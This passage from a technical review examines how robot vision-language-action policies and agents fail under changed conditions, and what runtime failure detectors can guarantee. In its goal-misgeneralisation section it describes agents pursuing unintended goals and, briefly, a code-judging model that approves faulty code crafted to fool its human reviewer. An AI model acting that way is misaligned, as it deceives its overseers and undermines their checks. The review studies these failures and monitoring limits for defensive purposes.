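ACT's performance barely changed when its instructions were paraphrased, removed, or replaced with random English words or another task's instruction. Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores language. The two-armed π₀.₅ policy lost 64% of its successes with a paraphrase, 72% with no instruction, 88% with another task's instruction and 91% with random words. ACT ranks first for robustness to changes in language, but it would be useless wherever the instruction has to specify the task. π₀.₅'s loss under paraphrase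 is a real fault, but some of its other losses were correct behaviour if the score still counted completion of the original task, because a robot told to do another task should not complete the original one.

A policy can also react to the words of an instruction without following it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, averaged the *LIBERO-PRO* results for π₀.₅ and found that it completed 0.75% of attempts when given a new task in a familiar scene.

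### Points lost and proportions lost

Papers do not always make clear whether a reported drop in success rate is absolute or relative. A fall from 60% to 30% is an absolute drop of 30 percentage points and a relative drop of 50%. A fall from 12% to zero is a smaller absolute drop, but the policy has stopped working. Morgan and colleagues say in one passage that paraphrasing the instructions lowered the two-armed π₀.₅ policy's success rate by 24.0%, and in another that it lowered it by 63.6%. The figures agree if the first is in percentage points, the second is relative, and the policy's success rate on the tasks covered by the first figure was about 38% before the paraphrasing.

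The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders, as *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study tested released versions of 12 VLA models, without further training, on 270 simulated scenarios. Some scenarios were new but used the same kinds of task, layout and instruction as the LIBERO training data, while others departed from them. Each rate below is an average across six abilities, such as visual perception and spatial reasoning.

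| Policy | Success within the rules (%) | Success outside them (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 64.1 | 45.5 | 18.6 | 29 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 47.2 | 14.8 | 32.4 | 69 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.3 | 3.2 | 34.1 | 91 |
| Nora | 12.2 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 100 |
| Mean of 12 models | 32.9 | 7.2 | 25.7 | 78 |

Nora has the smallest absolute drop in the table because its success rate was already low before the conditions changed. For a warehouse manager, the success rate under the changed conditions matters more than the absolute or relative drop, and for π₀.₅ that rate is still under half.

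Even on new scenarios that followed familiar rules, models that score above 90% on LIBERO averaged about a third in Xiao and colleagues' tests. SimpleVLA-RL, which had reached 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% across all the scenarios. Spatial reasoning was already weak within the familiar rules, at 16.0% on average. Outside those rules, the models did worst on tasks that combine several skills, averaging 2.8%, and nine of the 12 scored zero.

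Size did not explain the differences. π₀.₅, with about 3 billion parameters, beat all five models with 7 to 9 billion.

A policy can perform better than another on the trained tasks and still lose more when conditions change. In *Colosseum V2*, ACT completed 44.5% of two-armed attempts under unchanged conditions and π₀.₅ only 12.6%, but visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 points and π₀.₅'s by about 10. Morgan and colleagues attribute π₀.₅'s visual robustness to its pretraining on web images and its far larger image encoder, but the policies also differed in batch size, learning rate and number of training steps, so the cause is uncertain. A change can also make a task easier. For example, a larger banana was easier to scoop.

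### Several changes at once

The arm in the warehouse encounters daylight, glossy cartons and heavy items together. If two changes acted independently and each preserved 80% of successes, together they would preserve 64% (80% of 80%). Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and the policy consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. Testing each change separately therefore overestimates how well a policy will perform when changes occur together.

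Xiao and colleagues also applied two, four and eight changes at once. On average, models kept 16.5%, 8.5% and 2.9% of their normal performance, respectively. The models' rankings also changed. X-VLA kept 52.4% when the arm started in an odd pose and its movements were noisy, the best result of any model, but only 3.5% under the four-change combination.

These figures are close to a worst case. Xiao and colleagues chose the combinations because they greatly reduced the performance of the two strongest models without making both fail completely, and no survey of real sites shows how often such combinations occur. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of changes from the effect of their variety, since both increased together.

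### Checking simulation against a real arm

Morgan and colleagues rebuilt five of their single-arm tasks in a laboratory and trained an ACT policy on 60 real demonstrations per task. They tested it 20 times on each task under normal conditions and under each of six changes, then compared the 35 success rates with those from simulation.

The match was moderate, with an R² of 0.49, meaning that a straight line through the points accounts for about half of the variation. Their fitted line is

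simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1

so a task that succeeds 40% of the time on the real arm would succeed about 50% of the time in simulation. Relative effects carried over better. When they divided each rate by the rate under normal conditions, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. The simulator is thus more useful for finding out which changes hurt than for forecasting a failure rate.

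Chance accounts for some of the mismatch. With 20 attempts, a policy whose true success rate is 50% can easily score from 30% to 70%. The choice of changes is a more serious limitation. Morgan and colleagues tested changes to object size, several colours, lighting and a missing instruction. They did not move the camera or randomise the objects' starting poses on the real arm, though these changes are among the most damaging in simulation. Their simulator also handles only rigid objects, so it cannot model the transparent bags that the Siemens robot had to pack.

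### How much of the loss engineers can recover

A camera on the robot's wrist moves with the gripper, so its picture stays much the same when someone knocks the outside camera. In *LIBERO-Plus*, when the outside camera was changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The wrist camera also helped against poor lighting and image noise. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside view with black frames, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. But the wrist camera did not help when the robot's starting pose changed, and the version without it did slightly better.

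Training on more varied data recovers more of the lost performance. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful demonstrations that they generated in altered scenes. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and the overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success from a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new demonstrations contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the results show that widening the training distribution helps, but they are weak evidence about changes that nobody anticipated.

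*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training conditions on another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. The model succeeded in 74.0% of attempts in randomised scenes after training only on tidy ones, and in 95.3% after training on a mix of both. It has only 2.4 billion parameters, but it was pretrained on about 2.5 million robot episodes, plus human videos and still images that the team converted into movement targets.

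On *LIBERO-Plus* itself the same model reached 94.6% in November 2026, against a best score of 69.6% among the existing models in the original study. The collapse of October 2025 therefore no longer describes the best models on that benchmark. Other recent systems score lower:

- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall but 60.9% when the camera changes.
- *StellaVLA* (2026) supplies the policy with a structured example of the task and reaches 85.1%. This gained 23.5 points over a comparison model under camera changes and 0.1 points under layout changes, because the positions in the example no longer matched the scene.
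- *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model that scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% on *LIBERO-Plus*.
- *Leap-VLA* (2026) scored 69.2%, with 80.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 53.3% at the hardest.

A policy with a high average can thus still have the one weakness that matters at a particular site. For example, the 87.8% average would be of little use to the operator of a warehouse where cameras are often moved.

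Some losses need very little retraining to repair. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, suspected that a new viewpoint distorts the policy's internal description of the image while leaving its motor skills intact. To test this they froze π₀.₅ and allowed training to adjust only a scale γ and a shift β for each feature F of the image:

F′ = (1 + γ)F + β

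Adjusting about 4,000 parameters, with one demonstration per task, raised the success rate with new camera positions from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million parameters inside the image encoder brought it to 90.8%, and retraining with 467 million parameters did no better, at 90.3%. Because such a small correction restored most of the performance, the policy must have retained the skill. These methods still require someone to notice that the camera has moved and record new demonstrations.

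Training can also discourage policies from relying on irrelevant visual cues. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train an encoder to produce similar representations for two versions of the same video clip that differ in, for example, background or viewpoint. They then train the policy to predict the encoder's representation of the next few moments, which pushes it to represent how the task progresses instead of the scenery.

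In tests without a wrist camera, Kim and colleagues' policy averaged 69.1% under the four visual changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. A control policy given the same altered images but not the special training reached 38.2%, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain came with a lower score under normal conditions, 81.6% against 95.3%. On a real robot, the method kept success above 80% under visual changes, including moving backgrounds and cast shadows that were absent from the encoder's training. The plain version of the policy fell to 48% under one set of changes and 64% under another. They note that their method does not address other misleading regularities, such as habitual object positions or stock phrases in the instructions.

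In the most targeted approach, Xiao and colleagues collected scenarios in which all 12 models had failed, trained π₀.₅ on variants of some of them and tested it on the rest. Its score rose by 72.4 points on new tasks and by 31.8 points under a combination of four changes. Training on *LIBERO-Plus* data, which vary one factor at a time, raised the second score by only 10.9 points, even though it used more demonstrations. However, the two test sets contained only six and 11 scenarios, and the training data for the second test used the same four types of change. The result suggests that an integrator who knows a site's problems can fix many of them, but it does not show that the policy would be robust to unknown problems.

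### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that its trainers did not intend. For example, a policy asked to fetch the tomato sauce might skilfully fetch the alphabet soup instead. This differs from a loss of competence, such as when a policy fumbles a box because the camera has moved.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past pits and enemies. A program generates the levels, so their layouts vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which always stood at the far right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped the pits and avoided the enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end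 of the level.

The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" called for the same actions and earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to pursue the wrong goal.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises Langosco and colleagues' distinction as one between competence in reaching targets and the validity of the targets. It adds that failures of both kinds can share a cause. In an agent that proposes its own targets and then plans how to reach them, a poor estimate of which targets are feasible can lead to both bad targets and failed attempts.

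*Institutional AI* (2026) describes other experiments with the same pattern. In one, agents learned to find cheese in a maze where it always lay in the upper right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agents still navigated skilfully to the corner. In another, an agent in a three-dimensional world learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a red expert. It later followed an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and it continued despite signs of negative reward. These studies show that behaviour can reliably serve one outcome and neglect another when the two no longer coincide. They don't establish the broader claim that goals emerge spontaneously, although *Institutional AI* treats such studies as the most direct evidence for it.

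Robot policies can also fail this way. Kim and colleagues trained a vision-language-action (VLA) policy on two groups of tasks, filming one group only from the left and the other only from the right. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy never completed the requested task. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means it always performs a task from the other group, so in most of its failures it competently performed the wrong task. Kim and colleagues' training method raised success to 58% and cut that score to 0.05. In a similar test on a real robot, the method raised correct responses from 29.7% to 80.2%, and the policy never performed a task from the other group.

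*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether a different training objective could help when training rarely includes situations that reveal a misgeneralised goal. Suppose one training level in a thousand has a displaced coin worth 10 points, and an agent ignores it. The agent's average reward falls by only 0.01 points. Training never finds the exact optimum, so it can easily leave a loss this small uncorrected. The alternative objective is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent obtains. The agent's regret on the displaced-coin level is the full 10 points, so it can't count as nearly optimal under this objective.

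The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible under approximate training for average reward but not under approximate training for minimax regret. In its grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomised levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Current regret-based methods were less prone to it, although they did not always find a minimax-regret policy. These methods also need some revealing levels to select, so they could not have helped if every possible training level had the coin at the end.

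*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts trained agents into new environments with two objects, such as a plus sign and a cross, and records which one they prefer. It aims to predict which goal an agent will adopt from its training history and its behaviour in familiar conditions. The paper notes that the field lacks a predictive understanding of how such behaviour arises.

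The two kinds of failure differ in how easily they can be detected in a deployed policy. Lost competence tends to show up as jerky movements, repeated attempts or a task that never finishes. An agent that runs past a coin, however, moves smoothly through scenery much like that in its training data. A detector that looks for unfamiliar images or hesitant actions may find nothing unusual, and only a check against the intended outcome would reveal the error.

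### Language-model agents in new settings

Language models that act as agents face similar shifts when their tasks become longer or their surroundings change. Tang and colleagues test this with robots. Their agent is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It receives camera images, reasons about the scene and outputs how far the gripper should move and turn. Conventional control software then carries out the movement, and the model receives the result before its next step.

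Large commercial models can already do this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 80.6% of LIBERO attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and agents built on it have beaten the best previous policies on two other robot benchmarks. Tang and colleagues wanted the same ability in an open model with 27 billion parameters. They trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations and a reward of 1 for each completed task. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, which is below the scores of VLA models that learn from demonstrations of the same tasks.

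The comparison reverses when the task changes. The reasoning model succeeded in 57.4% of attempts at a new task in a familiar scene, about three quarters of its normal rate, compared with 0.75% for π₀.₅. Averaged over four kinds of change in the *LIBERO-PRO* benchmark, the gap was much smaller, with 62.1% for the reasoning model and 53.3% for π₀.₅. π₀.₅ performs well under some changes, and its main weakness is new tasks. Its figures come from earlier publications, not a side-by-side test.

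Tang and colleagues left the Long suite out of the first stage of training to test the model on longer tasks. The model reached 39.0% on that suite, compared with 0.4% before any training. Skill at short tasks therefore carried over to long ones, but with a considerable loss.

After training on a single simulated arm, the model was also tested on a two-armed robot in a different simulator. Its success rate at picking up objects was 10.7% before training and 39.9% after it. For aligning blocks, the rate rose only from 13.0% to 17.0%, a difference that could be due to chance with fewer than 200 attempts per model. On a real two-armed robot, the untrained model failed every time. The version trained on the single arm succeeded in 23% of 30 trials, and a version with further training on two simulated tasks succeeded in 60%. With so few trials, the true rate for the last version could plausibly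 be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

The action format was the same for every robot, and the model received a written description of the new arms and cameras. A software agent may have no such help when a button moves on a website or a supplier changes what a command does. The experiment therefore shows how well an agent copes with changes that have been described to it, which is easier than coping with undescribed ones.

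Some of the agent's failures were easy to recognise, because it sometimes requested a position that the arm could not reach and the control software rejected the request. Wrong goals in language models can be much harder to see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that are always right. It might learn to recognise correct code, or to predict what a human engineer would say. Both policies are perfect on the training data, but they diverge on faulty code written to fool the engineer. The second policy would approve that code in the same format as its correct verdicts.

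## Theory of what an out-of-distribution detector can guarantee

A detector turns what it observes into a single score s(x), where x may be one camera image or a whole run so far. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Designers choose the score so that higher values should indicate more unusual inputs. Two error rates describe how well this works:

false-alarm rate = P(s(x) > τ) for x from normal conditions

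missed-alarm rate = P(s(x) ≤ τ) for x from the conditions the detector should catch

Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in normal conditions and on 2 in unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms and misses 36% of unfamiliar inputs. Lowering it to 1 cuts misses to 16% but raises false alarms to 16%. Only a better score can reduce both. Researchers often summarise a score by its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random normal one. The AUROC is 0.92 here, and 0.5 for a score no better than chance.

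Engineers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on recordings of normal operation. The missed-alarm rate depends on conditions that people may not have seen yet, and most of the limits on detectors come from this difference.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain or about to fail

People use such scores to answer three questions, and in the warehouse the answer to any one of them can be "yes" while the answers to the other two are "no".

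| Situation | Is the input unlike the training data? | Is the policy uncertain? | Will the policy fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wallpaper behind the bin | Yes | No | No |
| Two identical bottles, either of which will do | No | Yes | No |
| A thin bag lying flat, common in training but hard to grip | No | No | Yes |

With the two bottles, the policy may be equally likely to reach left or right, and both work. For this reason, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, consider the variance of a policy's proposed actions a poor measure of its uncertainty. The policy may also let the bag slip even if it was trained on hundreds of similar grasps.

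Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a safety monitor by whether it rejects the model's errors, not by whether it recognises unfamiliar inputs. They brightened test photographs in steps and watched an image classifier's accuracy fall from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution. A detector that accepted all the original images and rejected all the brightened ones would let through the 6.3% of originals that the classifier gets wrong and, at the first step, discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set often contains examples that the model misclassifies.

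Unlike a classifier, which is right or wrong as soon as it answers, a policy may not fail until later in a run. Römer and colleagues want to flag situations from which the policy would not finish the task in time if it continued. Training a detector to recognise these situations directly would require many recorded failures, and collecting them can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Their detector therefore learns only from successful runs and uses unfamiliarity and uncertainty as proxies for future failure.

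### Why no detector catches every change

Any detector that doesn't flag every input accepts some set of inputs. If a change in conditions produces only inputs from that set, the detector flags none of them.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that even if the designer knows the normal distribution exactly, for practically any score there are other distributions on which the detector raises alarms exactly as often as it does in normal conditions. In one of the paper's examples, normal inputs form a round cloud of points that is densest in the middle, and the score depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Suppose each point moves in a circle around the centre until it reaches a fixed diagonal line through the centre. The points now lie on a line instead of in a round cloud, but the alarm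 rate is the same because their distances from the centre haven't changed.

The same could happen in the warehouse if bottles, boxes and bags all receive similar scores. A day with only bottles would then cause no extra alarms, even if the arm drops bottles most often.

One could object that a test of one input at a time can detect little, because each point on the diagonal might have come from the original cloud. A monitor that pooled many inputs could detect the line, but a robot usually has to act before it has collected many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers must specify which changes a detector should catch, because a score that is better at detecting some changes is worse at detecting others.

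### What normal data alone can teach

In practice, nobody knows the normal distribution exactly, so a program must learn the detector from examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when this is possible from normal examples alone. They call detection learnable if the total error approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of normal and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. If the pairs are unrestricted, detection is not learnable.

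Overlap between normal and unfamiliar images limits what a detector can guarantee. Suppose tilted items appear in 10% of normal images and in all unfamiliar ones. If 1% of images are unfamiliar, a rule that flags every tilt is wrong on 9.9% of images, and a rule that never raises an alarm is wrong on 1%. If half the images are unfamiliar, the error rates are 5% and 50%, respectively. The better rule depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which can't be learned from normal examples. An operator who fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate doesn't need to know how common they are, but still can't tell tilted normal images from unfamiliar ones.

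Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility theorem, for rules of limited complexity, that holds even when normal and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) dropped the limit on complexity and allowed the number of examples to depend on the distribution. Detection remained impossible, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, which may contain either unfamiliar inputs or normal inputs that the sample missed.

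Garov and Chaudhuri then looked for extra assumptions that make detection learnable:

| Assumption about normal and unfamiliar inputs | Can a program learn to separate them from normal examples? |
|---|---|
| No overlap | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance d | Yes |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions |
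| As above, and the normal distribution has a density | Yes, but no number of examples fixed in advance is always enough |

In the second and third rows, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough if the normal region has a bounded size.

If every unfamiliar input is known to lie more than a distance d from all normal ones, a detector can accept inputs within d of some training example and flag everything else. It will never miss an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as examples fill the normal region. But filling that region can take an enormous amount of data. Covering a square of width 10d takes at least 32 examples, while covering a ten-dimensional cube of the same width takes at least 3.9 billion. Camera images have far more than ten dimensions, although real scenes don't vary in all of them.

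These results suggest why detectors do well on many benchmarks. Photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers, for example, probably have a wide gap between them. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in such cases with a suitable set of rules, but may not be when the unfamiliar inputs closely resemble the normal ones. They warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. Fang, Li and Liu later found again, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

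### Scores that measure something else

A natural way to detect unfamiliar images is to train a generative model, which learns how probable each possible image is, and flag the images it rates as improbable. This method can miss unfamiliar images, since models trained on pictures of clothing have rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing.

Zhang and colleagues show how a very good model can give unfamiliar images a higher probability than normal ones. Suppose there are a million normal images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur. A model gives 99% of its probability to the normal images and 1% to the unfamiliar ones, spread evenly within each group. Each normal image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each unfamiliar image has a probability of 1 in a million. The model would produce a normal image 99% of the time, but a detector that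 treats more probable images as more familiar would rank every unfamiliar image above every normal one.

Zhang and colleagues blame the failures on these estimation errors, since a perfect model would give unfamiliar images a probability of zero if the two groups don't overlap. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect model measures the wrong thing. In their example, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2. Under a perfect model of the normal inputs, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, and a badly wrong model that places the normal inputs far below 0 would produce that better rule. The disagreement depends on whether the distributions overlap, which Zhang and colleagues concede nobody can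 test for real image collections.

Li and colleagues mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a detector that measured distance in those features had an AUROC of 0.537. Detectors that rely on the classifier's uncertainty have a different problem, because the right label can also be uncertain for a familiar photograph that contains two objects.

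A popular remedy is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. This signal weakens with more training data because the models agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs. Another remedy is to add a category for "anything else". When Li and colleagues trained this category on cups and skyscrapers, it worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice.

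Their argument applies less directly to a robot policy, where the aim is usually to predict failure. If a policy's internal features don't change with the wallpaper, a detector built on them can't detect new wallpaper, but the operator doesn't need that alarm. Römer and colleagues compute unfamiliarity from the policy's own features because, they argue, anomalies there indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw image. However, those features may also leave out something that matters. If they are the same for glass and plastic bottles, for example, the detector can't flag the glass.

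### Conformal calibration

Whatever the score, someone has to choose the threshold. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee on false alarms that makes no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution:

1. Run the policy under normal conditions until there are n successful runs.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these n numbers and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
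4. In later runs, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

With 50 runs and α = 5%, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It causes an alarm only if it ranks 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

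Step 2 uses the highest score in each run because a long run has many chances for a false alarm, even when the rate at each timestep is low. The runs must also come from the policy itself, not from human demonstrations, because the policy's errors compound.

With few calibration runs, the method can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. Römer and colleagues calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. With 10 runs, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, because with only 10 the threshold would have to be the 11th smallest score.

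The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. If many warehouses each calibrated a detector on 50 runs with α = 5%, about 28% of the warehouses would have an actual false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 3% would have one above 10%.

The false-alarm guarantee doesn't limit missed alarms, because the procedure uses no failed runs. A detector that assigned each run a random number would satisfy the guarantee but catch only 3.9% of failures. With 19 recorded failures, an engineer could limit missed alarms to 5% by setting the threshold just below their lowest score. But that limit would hold only for failures of the same kinds and in the same proportions as the recorded ones, and false alarms would no longer have a limit.

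### When normal conditions change

The ranking argument also requires the new run to be interchangeable with the recorded ones. A replaced camera, a retrained policy or a new season of daylight breaks this requirement, so the guarantee can lapse in the conditions where a detector is needed. If scores from normal runs follow a bell curve and the change raises them all by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 5% false alarms now produces 26%. If the change lowers the scores, false alarms become rarer, but the detector may miss more failures. Sinha and colleagues note that confidence measures in general are similarly hard to keep accurate under distribution shift.

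An operator might reset the threshold from recent scores without checking which runs were normal. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that this can make the detector miss dangerous runs it would otherwise have caught, in the worst case where their scores look exactly like the highest normal scores. Suppose the old threshold allowed 5% false alarms, and 10% of recent runs are dangerous and score above it. Adding the 5% of normal runs that also score above it brings the total to 14.5% of recent runs. Harmless runs could produce the same scores after a change in the light. A procedure that keeps false alarms to 5% in that harmless case must raise the threshold until only 5% of scores exceed it, and it then catches about a third of the dangerous runs (5/14.5). The loss may be smaller when the scores of dangerous runs are easier to distinguish from normal ones.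 Checking the outcome of each recent run before using its score avoids the ambiguity, but takes labour.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the detector catches 95% of dangerous episodes and raises false alarms in 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 episodes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
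|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or 1.9%. If one episode in ten were dangerous, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A supplier who knows only the error rates therefore can't tell a buyer how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how often danger arises at the buyer's site.

In the original example, half the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.095% while the detection rate stayed the same. Conformal calibration needs at least 1,051 successful runs to guarantee a rate that low, and with the higher threshold the detector would probably miss more of the dangerous episodes.

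A detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are real. With about one real alarm in every 54, responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the harm prevented outweighs the burden of 54 responses. An automatic two-second pause may easily meet this condition, but calling a technician each time may not.

### Alarms that leave enough time

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time for the fallback to finish before the harm occurs. Suppose a robot arm begins to lose its grip on a crate three seconds before dropping it. Lowering the crate safely takes two seconds, so the detector has one second to raise the alarm. If it scores only one new plan every half second and needs three unusual scores in a row, it will usually be too late, however accurately it predicts the drop. A quicker fallback, such as tightening the grip, would leave more time for detection, while handing control to a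 person may leave less.

Standard accuracy ignores when an alarm comes. Römer and colleagues note that a detector could score well by waiting until the last step of every run, when the outcome is nearly certain. It could also achieve the earliest possible detection by flagging every run at the first step. Their measure gives a correct alarm less credit the later it comes; for example, an alarm halfway through the allowed time earns half a point. This rewards early detection, but an operator still has to compare the warning time with the time their particular fallback needs.

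Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection. A detector that reacts to a single score will stop the arm for a passing shadow, while one that adds up scores from the whole run may recognise a failure mainly because the run has lasted too long. Römer and colleagues use a sliding window of recent scores as a compromise. What a detector measures also affects its timing. A score for unfamiliar inputs can rise before the arm has made any mistake, but it may also rise because of new wallpaper. A monitor that detects visible signs of failure avoids that false alarm, but it can't raise an alarm until something has already gone wrong.

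## Experiments that test detectors

Most detectors for robot policies learn only from successful runs. To test a detector, researchers run the policy under normal and changed conditions, sort the runs into successes and failures, and count the alarms in each group. The best detectors catch about nine in ten failures on tasks their developers chose. The share of successful runs that set off false alarms ranges from zero to more than half. A detector that works well with one policy may work badly with another.

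### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A policy's image encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called features. A simple detector can measure how far the current features z lie from those of normal runs, using the Mahalanobis distance

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

μ is the average of the features in normal runs, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A change therefore adds more to the distance when the feature normally stays almost constant. Moving a feature 5 away from its average gives a distance of 5 if its standard deviation in normal runs is 1, but only 0.5 if its standard deviation is 10.

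This method needs only a collection of normal features, though it works best when they form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Its main weakness is that it does not measure whether the policy can handle an unfamiliar input. Agia tested it on two simulated robots that together close the lids of a box. When the box had unfamiliar proportions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, and the detector raised a false alarm in every successful run. On PushT, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, a detector of this type did well because unfamiliar states and failures happened to occur together.

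Reconstruction error is another measure of unfamiliarity. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input x into a few numbers and rebuilds it as x̂. After training on normal data, it should rebuild unfamiliar inputs poorly, so the score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². However, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) notes that a flexible autoencoder can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs well, so the detector misses them.

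Agia applied the same idea to actions by adding noise to a planned movement and having the policy remove it. On the box task, this caught 37% of failures, with false alarms in 4% of successful runs. A version in which the policy rebuilt its new plan from the previous observation caught 92% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. The improvement suggests that checking consistency over time detects failure better than judging the quality of a single plan.

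Random network distillation uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. Engineers train the second to reproduce the first network's output on features from successful runs. The outputs differ little on features similar to those used in training and usually differ more on others, because the second network was not trained to match the first on them.

FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns how common different features are in successful runs. It trains a model to transform those features step by step into noise with a bell-curve distribution. Familiar features should end up near the centre and unfamiliar ones farther out, so FAIL-Detect scores features by their squared distance from the centre.

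Römer and colleagues compared their version of the FAIL-Detect score with random network distillation on five robot tasks. The FAIL-Detect score caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Random network distillation caught 89% of failures but raised false alarms in 55% of successful runs. Neither method uses the policy's planned actions.

### Sentinel: inconsistent plans and stalled tasks

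Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues first published in 2024, uses separate detectors for erratic and stalled behaviour. An erratic policy keeps changing its plan and may knock something over within seconds. A stalled policy may smoothly repeat a useless movement or confidently put an object in the wrong place.

To catch erratic behaviour, Sentinel compares successive plans. In the box task, the policy predicts 16 actions, carries out four and then predicts another 16, so the two plans overlap for 12 actions. Comparing only one plan from each step would be misleading. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, one plan may go left and the next right by chance. Sentinel therefore samples many plans at each step, 32 for the box task and 256 for PushT, and measures the statistical distance D between successive sets. It adds these distances up over the run:

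ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

The method raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that about 95% of successful calibration runs stayed below. When the boxes were resized, it raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. A simpler version that measured only the distance from the previous plan to the closest new sample raised false alarms in 73%.

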